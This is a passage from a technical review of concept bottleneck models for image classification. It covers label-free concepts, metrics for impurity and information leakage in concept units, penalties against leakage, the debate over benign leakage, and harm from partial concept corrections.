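| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

With labels from Grounding DINO, the trained predictor was perfect, but the true rule did barely better than guessing among the 36 classes. Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts. Each object lacks most of the concepts, so units can miss the ones that are present and still have a concept accuracy of 85%.

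Flipping a quarter of the labels at random did almost no damage, because random mistakes are unrelated to the image and cancel out during training. But the network can learn systematic mistakes. If a labeller marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the boat unit learns to respond to water. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the errors of all three labelling models were correlated with the network's activations, so those errors were at least partly systematic.

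A trained label predictor can be accurate even with bad concepts, because the units may still contain the information needed to predict the label. Suppose a network's activations are a and b, and the right score for a class is 3a + b. If two meaningless units compute u = a + b and v = a − b, the label predictor can get the right score by learning 2u + v, which equals 3a + b. With enough units, even random mixtures of activations are sufficient. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random mixtures.

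In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) showed that label-free bottlenecks can be accurate even with absurd concepts. They built bottlenecks for 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, using either random strings of letters or vocabulary from an article on Roman law as the concepts. Accuracy stayed above 85% in both cases. When they added a ReLU inside the concept predictor to make its calculation harder for the label predictor to undo, accuracy with random strings fell by roughly 25 points.

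A unit's meaning can be right or wrong whether the layers are linear or include a ReLU. The experiment shows that class accuracy can't be used as evidence that the concepts are sound. Tapli and colleagues propose checking the list of concepts before training by measuring how strongly each image's scores concentrate on a few of them. They compute the entropy of the 100 highest scores, which is 4.61 if the scores are all equal and falls as they become more concentrated. For the ImageNet photographs, the entropy was 3.66 with relevant concepts and 4.50 with terms from Roman law. For birds, it was 4.31 with the human-made attributes and 4.49 with the Roman law terms, so the vision-language model hardly distinguished the details of a bird's plumage from legal terms.

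### Concepts drawn from the network itself

Another way to avoid hand-made labels is to start with features the network already has and name them afterwards. Discover-then-Name, a method from 2024, trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of images. It names each feature after the word whose CLIP representation is closest to the feature's direction, then trains a linear classifier on the named features.

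This reverses the usual order, in which a person or a language model chooses the concepts and the network is then trained to detect them. It guarantees that each unit corresponds to something in CLIP's representation, but not that the name fits, because even the closest word may be a poor match. Users also can't request a particular concept, so a radiologist who needs a unit for bone spurs may not get one. For the same reason, Debole and colleagues had to leave the method out of their comparison, which required every model to use the same human-labelled concepts.

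## Measuring what else a concept unit encodes

A concept unit can predict its own concept perfectly and still encode much other information. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues constructed an extreme case by hand, with five concepts and one unit for each. A unit outputs a number between 0.95 and 1 when its concept is present and between 0 and 0.05 when it is absent. They divided each range into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so the unit's exact value also shows which of those four are present.

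Suppose the five concepts are airplane, sky, person, car and tree. An image with an airplane, sky, a car and a tree but no person has the pattern 1011 for the last four concepts, which is binary for 11. Counting slots from 0, the airplane unit outputs a number in slot 11, between about 0.984 and 0.988. The unit's output is above 0.5 exactly when there is an airplane, so its accuracy and AUC are perfect. But anyone who knows the code can read all five concepts from this one unit.

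A concept unit is pure if it predicts other concepts no better than the true label of its own concept does. This definition allows for concepts that occur together, unlike the strict definition of Rudin and colleagues. Leakage is any information in the concept units, beyond their own concepts, that the final prediction can use. It may concern other concepts, the class, or something nobody labelled. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else.

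### Extra information in trained units

Ordinary training produces looser versions of this code. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy task with three independent random numbers. The concepts are whether each number is positive, and the task is to predict whether at least two of them are. The network receives seven quantities calculated from the numbers. Since the concepts are independent, a unit that encodes only the first should predict the second and third at chance, with an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the AUCs for units in jointly trained bottlenecks.

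| Bottleneck | Unit | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three concepts labelled | 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| | 2 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| | 3 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Concept 3 missing | 1 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | 2 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The task may explain the impurity in the first three rows. The right answer agrees with each concept 75% of the time, so a unit whose value shifts slightly with the answer also carries information about the other two concepts.

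With concept 3 missing, the true labels of the other two determine the answer only when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise both answers are equally likely, so a predictor that uses only these labels can be right at most 75% of the time. The two-unit bottleneck was right more than 90% of the time, so its units must have carried information about the third number.

Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unlabelled unit, hoping it would learn the missing concept. The two labelled units still predicted that concept, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The unlabelled unit's AUC was 0.4 ± 0.4, and they conclude that it didn't align consistently with the concept. But an unlabelled unit can either rise or fall when the concept is present, so an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. The large spread may mean that the unit learned the concept in many runs and its opposite in others.

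Concept units can also encode extra information when they are trained separately from the task. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept predictor first, without any information about the task, which was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. They removed all fours and fives from the collection of digits, then used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts. Every true label was therefore "no", so a predictor using these labels could only guess. A predictor using the units' outputs was right 69% of the time.

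The network had not been trained on any 4s, so its outputs couldn't measure how much a digit resembled one, but they still varied from image to image. The output for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images differ most, and that position is enough to tell odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

Concepts that mean nothing to a person leak in the same way. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of images and defined each concept by which side of a plane an image falls on. With 100 such concepts, a classifier could tell odd digits from even ones with 78% accuracy using the true concept labels and 92% using the units' graded outputs. By the definition above, only the extra 14 points are leakage, because the 78% comes from the concepts themselves.

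### Two impurity scores

To measure impurity, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues start with a purity matrix that has a row for each unit and a column for each concept. To fill in an entry, they train a small neural network to predict the column's concept from the row's unit alone, and record its AUC on new examples. They then build a second matrix in the same way, using the true label of each concept in place of its unit. The oracle impurity score is the distance between the two:

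OIS = (2/k) · √( Σᵢⱼ (πᵢⱼ − π*ᵢⱼ)² )

Here k is the number of concepts, π is the matrix for the units, and π* is the matrix for the true labels. The factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose lamps and beds each appear in half of the images, and their labels agree in 60% of images. The true label for either one then predicts the other with an AUC of 0.6. Suppose also that both units detect their own concepts perfectly, but the lamp unit predicts beds with an AUC of 0.9 and the bed unit predicts lamps with an AUC of 1:

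```
units          true labels     difference
1.0  0.9       1.0  0.6        0    0.3
1.0  1.0       0.6  1.0        0.4  0
```

The score is (2/2) · √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The formula squares the differences, so a shortfall counts as much as an excess. A lamp unit that often misses lamps raises the score even if it carries no information about beds, so the score reflects both impurity and inaccuracy.

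The niche impurity score is meant to detect information about a concept that is spread thinly over many units. For each concept, it sets aside the units whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold, and measures the AUC of a network that predicts the concept from the remaining units. It averages these AUCs over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that the remaining units contain no information about the concept. The score makes no comparison with true labels, so concepts that occur together raise it even when every unit is perfect. At a threshold of 1, it sets aside no units, so the remaining units include the concept's own.

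As a test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared units containing the hand-built code with pure units, whose values fell at random within the same two ranges. They also calculated four standard scores from disentanglement research, for which higher is better. All figures are percentages.

| Score | Pure units | Coded units |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| Niche impurity | 66.3 | 72.4 |
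| SAP | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| Mutual information gap | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| R⁴ | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DCI disentanglement | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The standard scores hardly changed. For the mutual information gap, this is probably because of how the team estimated it. They used a histogram with 20 bins, each 0.05 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so all 16 slots fall into the same bin.

The oracle score detected the code but greatly understated it. The five concepts were only mildly correlated, and one concept's true label predicted another's with an AUC of about 0.58. If the small networks had decoded the code perfectly, every AUC would have been 1 and the score about 75%. They evidently missed most of it, so a low score doesn't rule out information that a better decoder could extract.

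### Bottlenecks compared with whitened layers

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used both scores to compare methods on three artificial data sets. One was a version of the task with three numbers. The other two contained small images of a single shape that varied in properties such as size, rotation and colour, with one yes-or-no concept per property. The methods included concept bottlenecks, concept whitening and autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images without concept labels.

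Bottlenecks with sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, were the purest on both scores. Whitened units had oracle scores at least as high as those of methods trained without concept labels. The methods trained on concept labels did better than the autoencoders on the niche score. The methods ranked in the same order whether the concepts were independent or strongly correlated.

The AUC of 0.993 that Chen and colleagues reported for their airplane axis measures only whether airplanes rank above other objects on that axis. It corresponds to one diagonal entry of the purity matrix and doesn't measure what the axis encodes about other concepts, so it does not necessarily contradict the result for whitening.

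The earlier example of airplanes and sky shows how the two results can differ. The whitened airplane unit had an AUC of 1 for airplanes, but it took a different value for each of the four combinations of airplane and sky. A small network can therefore also use it to predict whether there is sky, with an AUC of 1. With the true airplane label, the network could reach only 0.9. The same holds for the sky unit, so the oracle score is 0.14. Although the two units are uncorrelated, the value of either one determines the other exactly. This is possible because a lack of correlation rules out only a linear relationship.

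This can't be the whole explanation, since whitening also did badly when the concepts were independent. The data and networks differed too. Chen and colleagues fitted their axes to crops of single objects, in large networks already trained on photographs. In the artificial images, every concept has a value in every image, and the networks were small and trained from scratch. Whitening uses concept labels only to rotate a layer, while a bottleneck uses them to train all the layers below. Some of the whitened axes may also have been poor detectors, which would raise the oracle score too, and the published charts don't separate this from true impurity.

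A third difference is how much of a unit's output each test uses. A convolutional unit produces a feature map, which Chen and colleagues reduce to one number before calculating the AUC. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that whitened units were more impure when their small networks were given the full map.

Mahinpei and colleagues found the same in a network trained to classify whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They whitened its last convolutional layer and aligned two of the eight units with "is a 1" and "is a 2". In most runs, only one of the two aligned units reached a high AUC. They picked a run in which both exceeded 0.9 and which passed the other checks Chen and colleagues had proposed. A separate network could predict each of the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3" from the full map of any single unit with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 83%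 for always answering "no".

So each map contained much more than its concept. However, this network averaged each map into a single number before its final layer, so it couldn't have used most of that information. The finding matters more for earlier layers, where the next filters receive the whole map.

### What makes units less pure

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also varied the bottleneck and its training data to see what raised the impurity scores. Shrinking either the concept predictor or the label predictor raised impurity, and the concept predictor's size mattered more. They suggest that a small network has to use its concept units to store other information. But concept accuracy also fell, and inaccuracy raises the oracle score too, so part of the rise may come from lower accuracy rather than extra information.

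The experiment with backgrounds is more convincing because concept accuracy stayed about the same. The images came from eight classes, and the concepts fully determined the class. In one version of the training set, 75% of the images had a background shade of grey specific to their class. A bottleneck trained on these images predicted concepts about as well on clean test images as one trained without the shades, but it was much worse at predicting the class, and both its impurity scores were higher. Probably its units encoded the shade along with their concepts, and the label predictor relied on the shade.

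Bottlenecks that pass on raw scores instead of values between 0 and 1 also have more room to encode extra information, and their impurity was usually higher, though the niche score did not show this difference on one of the image sets. A bottleneck of each kind predicted concepts and classes with similar accuracy, but correcting randomly chosen concepts raised class accuracy with bounded units and lowered it with raw scores.

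A raw score has no natural value for "present", so the method of correction differs between the two, and that difference might have caused the drop. To check, the team compared two bottlenecks that both used raw scores and differed only in the size of the label predictor. Corrections helped the bottleneck with the larger predictor and harmed the one with the smaller predictor, which also had higher impurity scores.

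None of these data sets has more than six concepts, and the images are only 64 pixels square. Scaling up takes a lot of computation because the oracle score requires a separate network for every pair of concepts. The 112 attributes of the bird photographs would require more than 12,000 networks.

### Measuring leakage in bits

In 2025, two groups proposed alternatives based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A yes-or-no question with equal odds has one bit of uncertainty.

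Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more each unit reveals about the class than its true label does. For concept i, the concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [I(unit i; class) − I(label i; class)] / H(class) )

where I is mutual information and H is the uncertainty about the class before anyone sees the image. In the task with three numbers, H is one bit, and a true concept label supplies 0.19 bits about the answer. If a unit's exact value settled the answer, it would supply the full bit, and its score would be 0.81. A unit that reveals less than its label scores 0, because the score treats that as poor learning and not as leakage.

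A second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), does the same for pairs of units. It compares how much information two units share with how much their true labels share. Parisini and colleagues average both scores over the whole bottleneck.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the units together and measure what they add to the true labels:

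leakage = H(class | labels) − H(class | labels and units)

In the same task with the third concept missing, half a bit of uncertainty about the answer remains once the two true labels are known. If the units removed all of it, leakage would be 0.5 bits. With all three concepts labelled, the labels determine the answer, so leakage is always 0, even if every unit encodes the answer and the other two concepts. CTL would be as high as 0.81 in that case. CTL therefore measures whether a unit encodes more than its label, while leakage measures whether the bottleneck as a whole supplies information that the concepts lack.

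Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two uncertainties by training one classifier on the labels alone and another on the labels and units together. They tested this on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information went into the units. As they put in less, the leakage estimates fell in nearly all settings, but how steadily they fell depended on the classifier. Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) were the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true leakage cannot be negative. In a first test on bottlenecks trained on artificial data, leakage fell as training gave more weight to the concept labels.

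### How the measures compare

Parisini and colleagues tested their scores on bottlenecks whose units pass on only "yes" or "no" and whose two parts were trained separately. Such units have no graded values that could carry extra information. The new scores were close to zero, as they should be. The oracle impurity score, however, was about as high as for bottlenecks with substantial leakage. It also varied widely when they recalculated it for the same network, because each calculation requires training new helper networks. The niche score was high for every bottleneck they tried.

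This weakens the earlier comparison of methods, which relied on these two scores, though averaging over five training runs per method should have reduced the noise. Researchers still use both scores, for instance in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

To judge the scores, Parisini and colleagues replaced all of a model's unit values with the true ones and measured how much less accurate the model was than a label predictor trained on true values from the start. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with this gap in accuracy across bottlenecks with different settings. A correlation of 1 would be perfect.

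| Data | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six artificial data sets | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL did better than the oracle score on every data set. Parisini and colleagues say ICL did too, but the oracle score slightly beat it on three of the artificial data sets. How well a model responds to corrections is also an imperfect measure of leakage. As they note, a model can respond well and still leak, so a good leakage score shouldn't match this measure exactly.

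They then used the leakage scores to look for causes. Leakage was higher when units passed on raw scores and when concept labels had little weight in training. Increasing that weight never eliminated leakage, and at very high weights leakage could rise again. Removing concepts raised it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear label predictor for a nonlinear task raised it in 7 of 9.

The pattern was different in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Giving the concept labels more weight made each vector better at predicting its own concept and also more informative about the other concepts.

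### Real photographs with too few concepts

The clearest evidence of leakage in photographs comes from PartImageNet, a data set whose concepts are too coarse to tell its classes apart. It has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, which are parts that many classes share. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of bottleneck on this and two other sets of photographs, all with a ResNet-50. On PartImageNet, a predictor given the true concept labels reached about 12% accuracy. The three kinds of bottleneck that pass on yes-or-no values reached 9% to 10%. The three that pass on graded values or vectors reached 71% to 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network.

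Both groups predicted the concepts with at least 98% accuracy, so concept accuracy did not reveal the difference. The second group must have recognised the classes mostly from information other than the 40 concepts. Consistent with this, CTL was almost zero for the yes-or-no bottlenecks on all three data sets and higher for the others, especially where concepts were few and coarse.

Because CTL is an average over units, it can be small even when the units together leak a lot of information about the class. With 158 equally common classes, identifying the class takes 7.3 bits. If each of 40 units leaked a different fortieth of that information, together they would reveal the class completely, but CTL would be 0.025. Makonnen and colleagues' measure doesn't have this problem, but they have tested it only on artificial data.

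Alshami and colleagues also propose their own purity score. For each concept, they calculate how closely every unit matches the concept's true label, and subtract the second-best match from the best. If the lamp unit matches the lamp label with a score of 0.9 and the next-best unit scores 0.3, the purity is 0.6. Yes-or-no bottlenecks did better on this score too. Like the niche score, it doesn't correct for concepts that occur together. If lamps and beds nearly always appeared in the same photographs, a perfect bed unit would also match the lamp label well, so it would lower the purity of a perfect lamp unit.

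All these measures rely on concept labels, so labeling mistakes distort the results. If annotators often miss black bills that the unit detects, the unit's output will carry more information about the species than the label does, and CTL will count the difference as leakage. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that 72 of the 123 concept-bottleneck papers they reviewed used the bird photographs, whose labels are noisy and incomplete. As an alternative, they generate pictures of robots from nine body parts and assign each robot's class by a known rule, so every label is correct.

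## Whether extra information in concept units does harm

Most bottlenecks leak, meaning that their concept units carry extra information, but researchers disagree about whether this matters. Critics want to remove the extra information, while defenders reply that a model with too few concepts needs it. They disagree partly because they treat three questions as one, though the answers can differ for the same model: whether a unit's name describes what the unit contains, whether correcting the unit improves the prediction, and whether the model fails on new data.

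### A leak that helps and misleads

Suppose a network reads scans of cancer patients and recommends either surgery alone or surgery with drugs. Patients need drugs if the tumour is large or has spread. The training data have labels for size but not for spread, so the model has a single concept unit, "large tumour". Four kinds of patient are equally common:

| Tumour | Unit's output | Right treatment |
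|---|---|---|
| Small, not spread | 0.1 | Surgery alone |
| Small, spread | 0.4 | Surgery and drugs |
| Large, not spread | 0.9 | Surgery and drugs |
| Large, spread | 0.9 | Surgery and drugs |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit classifies tumour size correctly for every patient. The label predictor recommends drugs whenever the unit's output exceeds 0.25, and it is also always correct. If the predictor were given only the true size, its recommendations for small tumours would be guesses, so the leaked information raises its accuracy from 75% to 100%.

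A doctor who sees 0.4 for the second patient will probably conclude that the model recommends drugs because the tumour might be large, when the real reason is that it has spread. If the doctor sees that the tumour is small and corrects the output to 0, the model wrongly switches to surgery alone, because the correction also removes the model's only information about the spread.

Whether the model fails on new data depends on how it detects spread. If most patients with spread were scanned on one hospital's machine, the model may have learned to recognise scans from that machine. Its recommendations would then get worse at another hospital, although the unit would still indicate size correctly.

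Parisini and colleagues give a similar example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. Its concepts describe the tumour under the microscope, but the right treatment also depends on metastases elsewhere in the body. They argue that if the concept units carry hidden information about metastases, a clinician cannot supervise the model or safely correct it.

### Penalising everything except the concept

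The leak in the example works because the unit's output can differ between two patients with small tumours. Almudévar and colleagues penalise such differences by adding a third term to the loss of a jointly trained bottleneck:

Loss = E(label) + β · Σⱼ E(concept j) + γ · Σⱼ (zⱼ − mⱼ)²

Here zⱼ is the raw score of unit j, and mⱼ is its fixed target, +3 if the image contains the concept and −3 if it doesn't. The constants β and γ set the weight of each term. If two patients with small tumours have scores of −3.5 and −2.5, each adds 0.25γ to the loss. Moving both scores to −3 removes both the penalty and the difference that revealed the spread. Training also adds random noise to each score, which blurs small differences that remain.

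The third term is an information bottleneck, which is meant to minimise the information a unit carries about the image once the concept's true label is known. This quantity is too hard to calculate directly, but Almudévar and colleagues prove that it has an upper bound, which reduces to the squared distance above when the noise has a fixed size.

To test the penalty, they trained models on only some of the available concepts and measured how much information the units carried about the hidden ones. The score is the share of the uncertainty about a hidden concept that the units remove, beyond what the labelled concepts already remove. One data set contains images of artificial rooms, each with an object whose shape the model must name. The hidden concepts were the colours of the floor and walls, and they kept only images in which these colours and the labelled concepts together determine the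 shape. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Hidden information, rooms | Task accuracy, rooms | Hidden information, birds | Task accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Weak penalty | 2.5 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Medium penalty | 0.2 | 32.2 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Strong penalty | 0.0 | 30.1 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

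The penalty hardly affected how well the units predicted their own concepts. On birds, concept accuracy was 96.3% without it and 95.8% at full strength. In the rooms, the ordinary bottleneck also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. Even the weak penalty eliminated this information.

The weak penalty leaves more leakage in the rooms than the score shows. Models that passed on only yes-or-no concepts reached about 30% accuracy there, so a model with 100% must be using information beyond those concepts. Its units probably encode the shape itself, which reveals little about the colour of the floor or walls and so barely affects the score.

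On photographs, the penalty removed only part of the leakage. With the penalty at full strength on CIFAR-10, the score fell from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the leakage is difficult when images vary a lot.

In ordinary bottlenecks, correcting several concepts sometimes raised the error. With a weak or medium penalty, corrections generally helped more than in any other model tested. The exception was AwA2, a set of animal photographs, where all the models leaked little and corrections helped them all almost equally.

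Almudévar and colleagues argue that, since the concept units are as accurate as before, the lower accuracy shows that the model has stopped relying on information outside its concepts. They therefore don't regard the drop as a defect.

### Checking the filters behind a unit

The information-bottleneck penalty acts on a unit's output, but the filters that produce this output may still respond to the wrong things. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) masked the parts of a hummingbird that a concept bottleneck's concepts describe. The model correctly identified the bird anyway, and the scores of several affected concepts rose instead of falling.

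They therefore propose checking how a network organises the filters in a late layer. They sort the filters into 16 groups with similar activations and find the concept that each group matches best. Group coherence measures whether the filters in a group share that best match. For example, if a filter in a "hooked beak" group has a correlation of 0.3 with hooked beaks but 0.5 with red wings, it scores 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Concept coverage measures whether the filters relevant to a concept are in the same group. If four of the ten filters relevant to hooked beaks are in the main group for that concept, its coverage is 0.4.

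Huang and colleagues also trained a bottleneck with a grouping loss. Like the loss by Shen and colleagues, it rewards filters for resembling others in their group and differing from the rest. The table shows results for birds, with accuracies in percent. The last column gives accuracy with the background masked.

| Model | Coherence | Coverage | Concepts | Species | Species, no background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
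| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.610 | 0.409 | 90.8 | 65.3 | 36.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.759 | 0.172 | 91.5 | 68.8 | 35.4 |
| Bottleneck with grouping loss | 0.858 | 0.443 | 90.6 | 68.7 | 40.2 |

Concept accuracy was nearly the same in all three models, while coherence and coverage varied widely. The grouping loss made models less dependent on the background on all three data sets, though they still lost between 29% and 42% of their accuracy without the background.

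This is a good argument for looking beyond concept accuracy, but it is weaker evidence for these scores. Each result comes from a single training run. The combined score depends heavily on the number of groups, falling from 0.69 with eight groups to 0.38 with 64. A filter can also correlate with "hooked beak" by detecting the background behind birds that have one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present their scores as a direct measure of leakage.

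When they trained with only 10% of the concept labels, species accuracy fell to 10.4% in the ordinary bottleneck but only to 63.5% with the grouping loss. They attribute the higher accuracy to better-organised filters, but leakage could also explain it. The concept embedding model, which leaks by design, also kept 59.4%. A model that can identify species with so few concept labels may be using information other than the concepts.

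### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) starts from the fact that most concept lists are incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. Language models can suggest concepts, but bottlenecks built on their lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If the concepts don't determine the answer, an accurate model has to get the missing information from the image in some other way.

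In the cancer example, the model could keep the information about spread in a second, unnamed unit. The "large tumour" unit would then output 0 or 1 according to size alone, and correcting it would leave the information about spread intact. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the unnamed part of the model holds all the information about the answer that the concepts lack. Localisation means that everything a concept contributes to the answer is in the part of the model that a correction changes.

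The main test used the bird photographs with only 7 of the 28 groups of attributes, or 22 concepts. The test model was a hybrid bottleneck, with 22 units trained on concept labels and 500 with no labels. A single linear layer predicted the species from all 522. Training included an additional loss:

Loss = E(label) + λ₁ · E(concepts) + λ₂ · E(label, after setting all concept units to their true values)

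The last term trains the model to do well once someone has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it also encourages localisation. It is simpler for a network to read a concept from the unit where corrections put it than to store the concept again among its unnamed units.

The comparison was with an independently trained bottleneck, which has only the 22 concept units and leaks very little.

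| | Independent bottleneck | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy (%) | 47.6 | 73.3 |
| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Shared among the five largest weights per species | 4.45 (two training runs) | 4.31 (with the independent model) |

The hybrid also performed better over the full range of corrections, from none to all 22 concepts. The last row compares the units that matter most for each species. Of the five units with the largest weights in the hybrid, an average of 4.31 were also in the independent model's top five. Two independent models with different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the additional loss, the hybrid shared only 2.01, and corrections had almost no effect on its performance.

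Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the usual measures of interpretability don't show any harm from leakage, and that critics should specify a measure that could prove them right or wrong.

The comparison of weights offers limited reassurance, because many units with small weights can together contribute more to the score than a few with large weights. Suppose five concept units have a weight of 1 each and 500 unnamed units have a weight of 0.05 each. If every unit outputs 1, the concept units add 5 to the score and the unnamed units add 25. The hybrid's gain in accuracy shows that the unnamed units matter a great deal. Concept AUC doesn't measure what a unit encodes besides its concept, so impurity scores, which Espinosa Zarlenga helped to develop, would test the 22 named units more directly.

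In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without the concept loss, but kept the loss for corrected concepts and applied it to 22 arbitrary units in a late layer. Concept labels therefore entered training only as corrections. The network learned to respond well to corrections, although its units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of only 0.81. This suggests that a unit can be useful for correcting a concept even if it doesn't detect that concept very accurately.

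Leakage doesn't always make corrections useless, but the defence shows that it can when models have few concepts. Several leaky models did not respond to corrections when they had only 22 concepts, though every leaky model responded at least a little with all 112. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that leakage about the task can be useful when concepts are incomplete, but that information about one concept in another concept's unit is always undesirable.

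### Correcting some concepts but not others

The additional loss covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, but a doctor or birdwatcher will usually correct a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) examines what happens when some of the concepts have been corrected and others have not.

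They first prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage and still get much worse after a correction. To adapt their construction to the cancer example, suppose the model now predicts a risk score, with 1 point for a large tumour and 10 for spread, and misjudges size for 1% of patients. The unnamed unit stores spread only indirectly, by outputting 1 if the model's answers about size and spread differ ("large" but not spread, or "small" but spread) and 0 if they match.

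Suppose a patient has a small tumour that has not spread, but the model misclassifies it as large. The size unit and the unnamed unit both output 1. This combination correctly indicates no spread, and the label predictor gives a score of 1 instead of 0. A doctor then corrects the size to 0. The unnamed unit still outputs 1, and the new combination wrongly indicates that the tumour has spread, so the label predictor gives a score of 10. Correcting size raises the mean squared error over all patients from 0.01 to 1.

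In this model localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only about 0.08 bits out of one. Giving spread more points can make the harm arbitrarily large. The theorem weakens the defence less than it might seem to, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, which also depend on the label predictor. The additional loss would also discourage this arrangement, since a unit that stored spread directly would leave no error after the correction.

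The experiments therefore matter more. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Without the additional training loss, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average prediction loss by 0.0198. With it, correcting them lowered the prediction loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average prediction loss was higher at some point than before any corrections. Harm was more common when the concept list left more of the species unexplained.

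As a remedy, they penalise every step that makes the prediction worse:

penalty = max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

If the loss goes from 0.50 to 0.53, then to 0.48 and 0.40, only the first step raises it, so the penalty is 0.03. The training procedure samples such steps at random because 50 concepts allow too many combinations to check. With this penalty, the share of harmful orders fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

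These percentages make the problem look bigger than it was, because an order counts as harmful however small the rise in loss. The largest rise averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a rise of 0.0054 is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species from 78% to 77.6%. But these are averages over all test images, so they can hide much larger harm to individual predictions.

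Partial corrections can also do harm without leakage. Suppose a risk score adds one point for a large tumour and one for an irregular border, and the model mistakes a small tumour with an irregular border for a large one with a smooth border. The two errors cancel, so the score is right. Correcting only the size makes the score too low, and correcting the border as well makes it right again. Verghese and colleagues also point out that, even with a complete list of concepts, correcting one of several related concepts can create a combination that the label predictor never saw in training.

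### Leaks on damaged images

Extra information in concept units can also cause errors when images change. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random black and white pixels to photographs and then corrected the concepts. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting all the concepts gave the same accuracy on noisy images as on clean ones, because the corrections replaced everything the label predictor received. Concept embedding models remained much less accurate on noisy images even with every concept corrected, because each corrected vector still contained information from the damaged image that caused label errors.

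An ordinary bottleneck avoids this problem but pays for it on clean images. With a quarter of the groups of bird attributes, it reached 56.5% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the concept embedding model. To get the benefits of both, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a model called MixCEM, which represents each concept as

fixed vector + (1 − H) · vector from the image

where H is the model's uncertainty about the concept, in bits. If the model gives a concept a probability of 99%, H is 0.08 and 92% of the image's contribution gets through. At 90% it is 53%, and at 50% nothing gets through. The model was usually less certain about noisy images, so it relied less on the leak when the leak was least reliable.

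MixCEM was as accurate as the concept embedding model on clean bird photographs (74.5%) and improved much more with corrections on noisy ones. Without corrections, however, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. The method also depends on the model's uncertainty being high when it is likely to be wrong. If the model is confident but wrong about an unfamiliar image, the extra information still leaks into its prediction.

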